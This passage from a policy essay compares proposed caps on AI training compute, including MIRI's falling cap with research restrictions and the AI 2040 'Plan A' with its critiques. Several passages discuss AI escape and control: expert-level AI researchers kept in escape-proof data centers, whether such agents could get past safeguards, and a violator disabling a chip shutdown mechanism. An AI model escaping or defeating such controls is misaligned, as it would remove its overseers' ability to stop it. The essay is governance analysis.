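Changing the fraction doesn't help. If the parties allow runs up to 1.5 times the record, each run at the limit sets a new record and raises the cap by half. Six of these runs raise it more than elevenfold, and developers could complete them as quickly as their chips allowed. If the parties keep the one-tenth rule but count only recent models, the cap falls tenfold whenever the older models drop out of the count, until it forbids nearly all training runs. A relative cap works only when something other than the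 rule determines the size of the largest run.

### Anthropic's models under 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a hard test for these caps. Kaplan added that many had used considerably less. Citing a clarification by McCandlish, backslashN noted that the figure includes post-training, so a large amount of uncounted reinforcement learning can't explain it.

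According to a note in Willison (2025), Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model, and it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100-hour costs $2 and the chips run at half of peak speed, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $110 million, or roughly 1% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for things that a cap on the size of a single run doesn't limit, such as experiments, further training runs and serving customers.

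The proposed caps would have treated these models very differently:

- A cap of 10^24 would almost certainly have stopped the models that advanced the frontier. At the same assumed price, a run of that size costs only about $1 million, far less than Anthropic spent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- A cap of 10^25 would probably have stopped most of them, since a run at that limit costs about $11 million. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't settle how many fell below it.
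- A cap of 10^27 would have stopped none of them.

Even Anthropic's largest released models may fall under 10^27. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26, and he assumes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. He guesses that a larger model planned for 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, that would be the first Claude model blocked by a cap of 10^27. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would have been a bigger obstacle, since a single cluster running at that limit would need almost a year to train Fable 5.0.

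The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would still have given regulators some control over these models, because both require a license above 10^25 and a regulator could have refused to grant one. But that protection depends on the regulator's judgment about each model, which a single number was supposed to make unnecessary. The 10^27 cap itself would have had no effect on the models that moved the frontier in 2026.

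The result also depends on the counting rule. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the recursive definition in *Keep the Future Human* would add the computation behind Mythos 5 to the total for Opus 4.8, while a count of Opus 4.8's own training would leave it out. Two inspectors using different rules could then disagree about whether the model was legal, even if both measured it correctly.

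## Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

A fixed cap permits more effective compute as algorithms improve. One remedy is to lower the cap at the same rate, which keeps the permitted amount constant. In the Time magazine essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide ceiling on training computation and wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years" to offset better algorithms. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues later wrote their draft agreement.

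### From a moving ceiling to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. He thought this was far too short, because making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. He didn't say where the ceiling should start or how fast it should fall. He wanted no exceptions, even for militaries, though he might have exempted models trained only to solve problems in biology. He said he would drop that exemption if it complicated an agreement.

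A cap that falls as algorithms improve could not last thirty years by itself. If it starts at 10^24 FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it has to fall to about 5 × 10^9 FLOP after thirty years. One H100 chip performs that many operations in five millionths of a second. Algorithms probably can't keep improving at that rate for thirty years, but the cap would become impossible to enforce long before then.

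The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, tries to deal with this problem. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The draft sets no timetable for lowering the cap. It leaves any cuts to officials and restricts research to slow algorithmic progress.

### What the draft forbids, monitors and exempts

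The ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is deliberately cautious. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why forecasts can't establish how much computation is dangerous. Researchers can predict a model's loss from its training FLOP, but they can't reliably translate loss into real-world abilities, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

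MIRI's cap is meant to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous models. This goal is narrower than stopping any model from surpassing those that already exist, which someone worried about job losses might want. MIRI did not consider the frontier models of 2025 unacceptably dangerous, so its cap of 10^24 is not an estimate of where danger begins. It recommends staying below the level of those models because nobody knows how much further developers could safely go.

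Part of the safety margin is probably already gone. MIRI assumed that an agreement would take effect in one to two years, and a year has passed since then. At g = 3, that year would have closed the gap between the cap and DeepSeek-V3.

The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have released the weights (the learned parameters) of many of them, so governments couldn't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications. Anyone could keep running these models and train them further up to the limit. Of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, only this one sets a numerical limit on post-training.

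This limit may matter more than the main cap. A developer who starts with an old frontier model benefits from all the computation used to train it, so the most capable legal models would probably be modified old ones. Better post-training methods would improve them further, so if the cap falls to offset better algorithms, this limit would have to fall too. The draft also applies the limit to each run, so the parties would have to say whether inspectors add up successive runs on the same model.

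To get approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing, and they can refuse it or demand changes. Officials may also pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. To prevent disputes about number formats, the draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

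MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident and models of that size have so far seemed innocuous. Monitoring training from this level up would also show officials what current methods can do. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days if they used 8-bit numbers and ran at half their peak speed. They would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, without monitoring, and requires larger clusters to be in declared facilities.

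Scher and colleagues, unlike Yudkowsky, allow exemptions. Officials could authorize larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, or approve such runs by default if they are below 10^24.

### The argument for a falling cap

The case for lowering the cap rests on three premises:

1. A model's capability determines how much harm it could do.
2. Effective compute determines capability.
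3. Training methods keep getting more efficient.

If all three hold, a cap that is only just safe today will be too high next year.

The first premise is too strong. A model's goals, its users and the safeguards around it also affect the harm it could do, and the exemption for self-driving cars implies that a highly capable system can be safe if its abilities are narrow. But the argument still works with a weaker claim, that a model below some level of general capability can't cause a catastrophe. This is plausible, although the level could be lower than it first seems. *The Closing Window* counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. Better safety methods could also make a given level of capability less dangerous, which would be a reason to raise the cap.

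A comparison of two OpenAI models seems to count against the second premise. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining alone would not have covered that training, and would give developers a reason to do more of it. The draft avoids this by counting reinforcement learning as training. But drafters who set the rate of decline using data on pretraining alone would lower the cap too slowly.

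The second premise also risks being circular. When a model performs better than expected for its FLOP, researchers attribute the difference to better methods, so effective compute follows capability more or less by definition. The premise is informative only if a single g works for different abilities and run sizes, and the MIT experiments suggest it doesn't.

A new technique can improve efficiency more at one scale than another, which affects how far the cap should fall. Suppose it makes runs of 10^26 FLOP four times as efficient but runs near 10^24 FLOP only twice as efficient. If officials relied on the first figure and cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to a quarter, they would halve the effective compute they meant to keep constant. The draft lets officials test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so they could avoid this mistake by measuring progress at the scale the cap affects.

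History supports the third premise. Algorithms also seem to have a lot of room to improve, since today's models need far more data than people do to learn, as Scher and colleagues note. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that some advances help even at low levels of computation, so even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress. If these methods also help large models, researchers can develop them on small ones with little computation.

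However, efficiency may rise more slowly under a falling cap than it has in the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that ever-larger training runs drove much of the measured gain. Efficiency would probably still rise, because many of the improvements that Barnett cataloged took little computation to develop.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. A schedule based on the average rate would leave the cap too high after such a jump. Annual cuts have a similar problem even when progress is steady. At g = 6, the permitted effective compute rises sixfold between cuts, so the parties would have to set each year's cap for the methods they expect at the end of that year.

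The argument has an unstated fourth premise, that the cap starts at the highest safe level. If training becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, a cap of 10^24 can stay unchanged for about four years at g = 3. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so the parties would not know how long they could wait before lowering the cap. Lowering it from the start is the cautious choice, but the sooner the cap becomes too low to enforce, the greater the drawback.

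### When the number becomes too low to enforce

The time a cap takes to fall from C₀ to a lower level C₁, if the parties divide it by g each year, is

**t = ln(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln(g)**

The table applies this to a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP. It also shows how long H100s would take to reach each level, using the draft's assumptions about speed.

| Cap (FLOP) | 16 H100s reach it in | One H100 reaches it in | Years to fall this far at g = 3 | At g = 6 | At g = 60 |
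|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^23 | 73 days | 3.2 years | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10^22 | 7.3 days | 117 days | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | 18 hours | 12 days | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 10^20 | 1.8 hours | 28 hours | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

When the cap reaches 10^22, anyone with 16 H100s can break it in a week, and the draft lets people keep that many chips without monitoring. Inspectors would already be struggling to find clusters by then. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could find every cluster of eight.

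According to *The Closing Window*, limits on computation would probably become infeasible if, for example, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. Such a card is slower than an H100, but at a tenth of the speed it would still reach 10^21 FLOP in about four months. To enforce the limits, governments would have to monitor gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

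The limit on unmonitored chips would become a problem sooner than the cap. At the start, the largest unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach the cap, which makes secret training impractical. To keep this margin, the parties would have to shrink the permitted cluster as fast as they lowered the cap. At g = 3, the limit would fall to about five H100s after one year and below one after two and a half. At g = 6, it would fall below one H100 in about a year and a half.

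An unenforceable cap wouldn't be an immediate catastrophe, because someone who secretly trained a model slightly above the falling cap would get roughly what 10^24 FLOP bought at the start, and such models already exist. The danger becomes serious when a hidden cluster can train something far more capable. If that would take 10^26 FLOP at the start, the required computation falls to 10^22 FLOP after 8.4 years at g = 3, which is 4.2 years after the cap itself reaches that level. A low starting cap therefore gives inspectors some room for failure, though nobody can say how much.

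### Restricting research so that the cap can stay put

These time limits all depend on g, which the draft tries to reduce by restricting research on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and methods for training a model across many separate sites, which would help developers avoid monitored facilities. Officials would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Governments could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

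Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for doing it here. Gradual progress would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters. A breakthrough could undermine the agreement with little warning. And researchers might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far fewer chips.

The list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP supports the ban. A secret laboratory that found a better algorithm could not use it openly in a large monitored cluster, because inspectors would see an unfamiliar method. If the list worked perfectly, new methods would never reach declared runs, and the 10^24 FLOP cap would not need to fall.

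The weak point would be training runs below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody checks the methods. MIRI describes the arrangement as two gambles. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with algorithms and data from before the agreement. The second is that illicit research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. Both gambles could fail if someone has a large secret cluster.

The more effective the research ban is, the more slowly the cap would need to fall. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If the logarithm of efficiency grew in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10% would make every period in the table ten times as long. The cap would take about 42 years to reach 10^22 at g = 3, 26 years at g = 6 and 11 years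 at g = 60. These estimates are probably too optimistic. Research usually has diminishing returns, so a 90% cut in effort would slow progress by less than 90%, and the people who broke the law might be unusually capable or have a government behind them.

Enforcing a research ban would also be hard. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify one and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best for finding secret projects. At declared companies, AI systems could check code for forbidden work, and an unexplained improvement in test results would be a reason to investigate. Enforcement is easier because few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, although tens of millions of people may know the basics.

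AI systems that can do the research would remove much of this advantage. A secret project would then need chips but few experts, and software is easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. If so, a research ban would depend on finding hidden chips, the same problem that makes a very low cap unworkable.

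### Surveillance and the cost to harmless work

Scher's list includes interviews with researchers, monitoring software on their work devices, lie detectors and sting operations. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is riskier, because a superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They suggest international oversight and narrowly defined powers as safeguards. Automated checks could also report violations without revealing the rest of a company's work.

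That reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. A better defense of the research ban is that it would intrude on privacy less than the alternative. Without the ban, governments would sooner or later have to monitor ordinary computers, which would affect far more people than monitoring several thousand specialists.

A stronger objection to lowering the cap is that it would restrict more harmless uses. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the initial cap mostly affects companies and well-funded laboratories. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000, so a cap at that level would also affect many university groups and small firms. Exemptions would help some of them, but officials would have to judge whether a medical model, for example, was also a capable general one. Preventing AI from automating research could restrict harmless uses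 even more. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data, which would probably make new models much worse at programming, one of their most useful abilities.

Safety research could suffer too. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that work on making models safe is almost inseparable from work on making them capable. It says that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and produced mostly theory. The draft partly addresses this concern by letting researchers keep experimenting on dozens of powerful existing models, which they lacked before 2020. But to develop a training method that made models both safer and more capable, they would have to rely on exemptions, and on officials who could tell useful safety work from forbidden research.

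### Losing consent and running out of time

A falling cap also needs continued support even as it bans more activity every year. *The Closing Window* warns that people may come to depend on AI and that AI companies will gain political influence, both of which make restraint harder to sustain. One reply is that if developers can use the newest methods, the best model they can legally train stays about as good as it was at the start and becomes cheaper, so they lose only the improvements they would otherwise have made.

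Under the MIRI draft, however, this reply fails for runs above 10^22, because developers may use only approved techniques in those runs. If secret research led officials to lower the cap, law-abiding developers would have less computation and the same methods, so their new models would get worse. Officials could approve the new methods to compensate, but that would spread the discoveries they were trying to contain. They would do better to leave the cap for monitored runs unchanged and tighten the limits on unmonitored ones.

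The loss would be smaller because hospitals, firms and individuals could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues also propose phasing in the agreement, starting with transparency measures, and expect political will to grow as leaders learn about the risk. This may be enough to get an agreement signed. Support is less certain to survive years of tightening without a catastrophe, especially since voters could not tell whether the agreement had prevented one or the danger had been exaggerated.

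A falling cap is also harder to enforce by military force. Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike, and the draft permits military action as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. In the forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter called it insane to risk nuclear war unless catastrophe was almost certain. Another replied that smaller countries might comply once the major powers had agreed. The threat of force is most credible against large, visible facilities. As the cap falls, the forbidden activity moves into buildings that nobody can identify, where airstrikes are of little use.

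Eventually the regime would probably fail or have to be replaced. The draft has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it may not last as long as necessary. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. They argue that even a temporary agreement is worth having, because it gives researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI safe. Without effective limits on research, a cap of 10^24 that falls with g = 3 would reach 10^22 in about four years, far less than the thirty that Yudkowsky thought might be necessary. If safety research hadn't succeeded by then, leaders would face a choice that the draft describes. They could keep the agreement and risk a secret project building superintelligence, or abandon it and build superintelligence themselves.

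## Raising the cap on a schedule

A falling cap requires developers to give up more every year. An agreement could instead let AI advance at a limited pace. OpenAI suggested this twice in 2023. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the computation used for new models grows. In May Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers could agree on a yearly limit to the growth of frontier capability, backed by a new international organization. Neither essay proposed a figure for its limit.

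The February essay suggested limiting training FLOP, while the May essay suggested limiting model capabilities, which also improve when researchers find better methods. A drafter who wants to limit capabilities by limiting FLOP has to convert the growth rate for capabilities into one for FLOP.

### From a growth rate to a nominal cap

Suppose the parties will let effective compute grow by a factor of m each year. Effective compute is the nominal cap multiplied by g^t, so the cap has to follow

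**C(t) = C₀ × (m ÷ g)^t**

If effective compute may grow fourfold each year and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, m ÷ g is two thirds, so the cap must fall by a third each year. If the agreement also prevents algorithms from improving, g is 1 and the cap can rise fourfold each year. The table starts from a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and in every row the permitted effective compute after three years is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

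| Yearly gain g | Yearly change in the cap | Cap after 3 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (algorithms held still) | × 4 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 2.1 | × 1.9 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | × 1.33 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 4 | none | 10^24 |
| 6 | × 0.67 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 9 | × 0.44 | 8.8 × 10^22 |

So "rising" and "declining" describe the number in the treaty, not how permissive the treaty is. At g = 6, a government that wants fourfold growth and one that wants no growth would both vote to lower the cap, the first by a third and the second by five sixths.

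A schedule written in advance also depends on a forecast of g. If the drafters expect 3 and raise the cap by a third each year, but g turns out to be 6, effective compute grows eightfold a year. After three years it is 512 times the starting level, instead of the 64 times the drafters meant to allow.

Even a schedule based on the right value of g only postpones danger. If models become dangerous at a hundred times the initial effective compute, developers would reach that level in 3.3 years with fourfold growth a year, or 6.6 years with twofold growth. Without a limit, they would reach it in about a year and a half if computation grew fourfold and methods improved sixfold each year. A growth limit is therefore useful mainly if people use the extra time or if growth eventually stops.

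OpenAI's simpler suggestion might achieve most of what the other one was meant to. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and assumes that investment in computation also drives algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, growth in task length is proportional to growth in computation, so halving the growth in computation would halve the growth in task length. But the model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without more chips. The best-known plan for a rising limit was written to prevent such a singularity.

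### Plan A's timetable

That plan is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, whose executive director is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in extinction or in a few people holding power irreversibly. *AI 2040* instead recommends a policy called Plan A and follows it year by year, assuming that the American government carries it out. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in their announcement that superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario and would have arrived in 2030 without the plan.

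| Period | What developers may build | Growth in the total stock of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, and new training stops | Not specified |
| 2030 to 2033 | Training resumes, under a capability ceiling that rises | About 5× a year |
| 2034 to about 2035 | The ceiling reaches the level of top human experts | 1.3× to 2× a year |
| About 2035 to 2040 | Almost no further gains in capability | 1.3× to 2× a year |
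| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI systems they trust, and superintelligence follows | Not specified |

The growth rates come from one of the plan's supplements, which gives them as powers of ten (0.7 a year at first, then 0.1 to 0.3). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes both countries raising the ceiling at the same rate and time. The dates are less firm than they look in the table. According to Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, training resumes in January 2030 because the scenario assumes that governments quickly become confident they can prevent the theft of model weights. If they weren't confident, they could stay paused. So Plan A has a timetable, but officials would have to decide at each step that it was safe to continue.

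Most of the improvement is supposed to come from more computation rather than better algorithms, because chips are easier to keep from secret projects. Plentiful computation also lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as very large models that reason in readable text instead of "neuralese," the researchers' term for internal states that no person can read. Companies must publish their research, and the participating countries, which the plan calls the Consortium, ban techniques they consider too dangerous.

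The plan limits capability directly and limits the total stock of chips, but it doesn't publish a maximum FLOP for a single training run. If the largest run always used the same share of the stock for the same length of time, the permitted FLOP would grow as fast as the stock, about fivefold a year until 2033. If algorithms didn't improve, effective compute would also grow fivefold a year. But one author assumes that algorithms and data would still supply half of the progress, in which case effective compute would grow about 25-fold a year.

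That is not slow by current standards. It is slow only compared with the intelligence explosion the authors otherwise expect, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. Astral Codex Ten cheerfully accepts this, and argues that progress under the plan would still be faster than most technology enthusiasts imagine. For a reader who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, Plan A is better understood as controls on rapid growth, with a stop at the end.

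Later in the scenario, the countries explicitly limit growth in their total production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year and issue permits for it, according to a rule quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review. The American limit in 2032 is 5 billion H100 equivalents, about 250 times Epoch AI's estimate of what the whole world has had so far. The reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, at least for robots, because there is no obvious way to divide the permits. A limit per person would favor the United States, while one based on what each country already has would favor China.

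### The case against standing still

The paper argues against governments stopping permanently in 2029, even if the danger is great, because of compute overhang, the potential that builds up while an agreement holds capability down.

The argument for raising the cap on a schedule starts from the observation that agreements end. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties, which lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine undid the last of them, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, guesses that an AI deal has a 35% to 40% chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years, and the group's guess for ten years is about 50%. A constant yearly risk would bring the ten-year figure to around 60%, so the group must think that a deal becomes less likely to fail once it survives its first five years. Lifland expects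 this because more capable AI would help people develop technology for verifying and stabilizing the deal, although he grants that AI progress could also destabilize it.

The means of raising capability may keep growing during a halt. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and researchers make methods three times as efficient without being allowed to use them. After five years, a government that broke the agreement could train with about 7,800 times the effective compute it had been limited to. If the agreement also closed chip factories and restricted research, much less would accumulate, and this part of the argument would lose most of its force. One of the authors said that dismantling the chip supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter far more, because no legal project would be ahead of it.

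The argument also assumes that a sudden release is worse than steady growth. This is plausible, since people who get new capabilities gradually can find faults in one generation of models before building the next. *Plan A by AI 2040* is not convinced that speed is a major cause of risk. It expects the outcome to depend more on how much researchers know about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) when the explosion begins. That knowledge grows during a halt, so a later, faster explosion could be safer than an earlier, slower one. It also says that an explosion doesn't have to run at top speed, because the people and AI systems involved would have some influence over its pace. A race would leave them little room for caution, though.

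More capable models make better safety researchers. In Plan A, millions or even billions of expert-level AI systems work on alignment during the second pause, inside data centers designed so that they can't escape. Lifland argues that if the deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have produced a great deal of useful safety research, much more than a halt would have. Under Plan A, researchers would also be studying systems close to the dangerous kind. One of his co-authors compares an early halt to a long safety pause before the transformer was invented, after which researchers would have had to discard most of their results.

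This step is the riskiest because it requires people to build the very systems they are worried about. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) thinks no amount of regulation would keep millions of such agents under human control. Other critics doubt that AI systems are good at the parts of alignment research that limit its progress. The case for this step is strongest if there is a range of capability in which AI can do original safety work but can't get past its safeguards. Plan A places the level of top human experts within that range, but nobody has tested this.

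### Davidson's dry tinder

Plan A also lets computing power build up while it holds back software. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. He estimates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then failed, whoever restarted the race would have up to 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030.

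Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Larsen gives the group's best guess as a factor of six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The table shows how long an explosion would last if it would have taken a year with 2030's computing power.

| Speed-up for each 10× of computing power | If the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
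|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The right-hand column extrapolates far beyond Larsen's figure, which describes a tenfold cut in computing power. The table applies that figure four times in the opposite direction. Some research steps have to happen one after another however many chips there are, so an explosion lasting a few hours is hard to believe. The 2033 column is more credible, and two weeks would still give governments little time to respond.

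Banned techniques accumulate along with chips, because companies publish them before the Consortium bans them. A government that broke the deal could use all of these techniques at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and know-how to start an intelligence explosion, which would give each of them a reason to act before the others do.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson says that if an uncontrolled explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan could create a new danger.

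Under this objection, the overhang argument also counts against Plan A. Plan A rejects a long halt because potential builds up during it, yet it includes its own halt from about 2035 to 2040, during which computing power grows roughly another tenfold. The difference is that expert-level AI systems are expected to be doing safety research by then. The defense of Plan A therefore depends mainly on the value of that research, and little on the claim that steady growth avoids an overhang.

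### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The authors knew about this problem, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. To address it, they propose "mutually assured compute destruction," in which the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. If either side broke the deal, both would lose nearly all the computing power they had added.

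Davidson doubts this would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be well under way, and the violator could copy its model weights to safety before losing its data centers. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism.

His greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first and suffer retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage the other side from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or keep its data centers and join the race. Destruction would also have to cover chip factories and robots, which would make up much of the economy by the late 2030s, because otherwise the violator could quickly rebuild. China would also fall further behind. Each country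 keeps a protected reserve of chips, divided roughly as computing power was before the deal, so destruction would take China from over half of America's computing power to a tenth.

The scenario partly answers this. If the deal collapsed, China would move to seize the American data centers in Mongolia, and the United States would wreck them itself to keep them out of Chinese hands, so nobody would have to bomb anything. This makes sense if the deal collapses openly, but it helps less with a secret violation, where the violator wants its data centers intact and the other side isn't sure anything is wrong. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by another writer, contrasts this with nuclear weapons. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts would probably argue about what evidence of a forbidden AI project meant.

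Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies.

### Growing by software instead

His main alternative reverses the plan. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. This resembles a constant nominal cap on training, except that governments would intend the resulting growth in capability.

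Davidson argues for starting with software because it keeps more options open. If software turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could build more chips and switch. If they began with chips and then found that they couldn't verify the deal, they would have to destroy very valuable data centers, and few would agree to do that. He admits that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that safe, readable reasoning may require a lot of computation. He isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards software.

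His alternative also gives the parties much less control over the pace, because it relies on algorithms for its growth. The value of g is so uncertain, and governments can't set how quickly researchers have good ideas the way they can set how many chips a factory ships. They could slow the pace by restricting research, but then they would need the enforcement that makes a falling cap so intrusive.

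Larsen's response was conciliatory. His list of scenarios he would like someone to write included a version of Plan A that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which he said would be easier to enforce.

### Plan S and the odds

The authors compare Plan A with several other policies and consider an indefinite halt, which they call Plan S, one of the few serious rivals. Larsen defines it as a halt to all progress in frontier capabilities, meant to last at least a few years. Versions differ in what would end the halt, such as progress in alignment or reliable lie detectors. Lifland's preferred version lasts at least three to five years and then allows growth at a much slower rate than Plan A does. The falling cap in the MIRI draft is a similar policy.

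Lifland thinks Plan S is better than racing but worse than Plan A, mainly because he expects the deal to fail before a halt has achieved enough. If he thought the deal was very likely to last, he would rate the two plans about equal and might prefer Plan S. Plan S is simpler, at least at first, and avoids the risk of officials raising the ceiling too fast. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds a political consideration. Under Plan A, rapid growth pays for a dividend of $45,000 to each American in 2032, while voters under a halt would get much less.

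Several of the authors have put numbers on these judgments.

| Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A great future, after ten years of Plan A carried out well | 95% |
| A great future, after ten years of a crude slowdown enforced by strict compute caps | 50% |
| A great future, with no slowdown | 20% |
| The deal dissolves or degrades badly within ten years | About 50% |
| A secret project matches top human experts undetected before 2040, under Plan A | About 10% |
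| A secret project overtakes the legal ones, or is about to and forces their hand, under Plan A | About 20% |

All of these are personal judgments, and the first three come from one author. None of those three matches Plan S exactly, though the crude slowdown is the closest to the training caps in other proposals. The 95% estimate is conditional on Plan A going well for ten years, which the same group gives only about an even chance.

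A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose each deal has a 50% chance of failing, and that failure leaves the world no better off than having no slowdown. The chance of a great future is then about 58% with Plan A and 35% with the crude slowdown, which halves the gap between them. If Davidson is right and a failed Plan A is worse than no plan, the first figure drops further, to 48% in the extreme case where failure rules out a great future. Plan A still comes out ahead, but only because of the difference between 95% and 50%, which compares a well-run plan with a badly run one. Someone who expects governments to run Plan A badly has no reason to accept that comparison. Officials running Plan A would have to make many fine judgments about which models are safe, whereas a halt would mostly require them to keep refusing permission.

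### A limit that rises with a delay

Since publishing the scenario, the group has turned to what one country could do alone. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he somewhat regretted writing a story in which nothing important happens until China agrees to a deal, because domestic rules might be easier to achieve and might make a deal more likely. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers four options for such rules, starting with a temporary pause.

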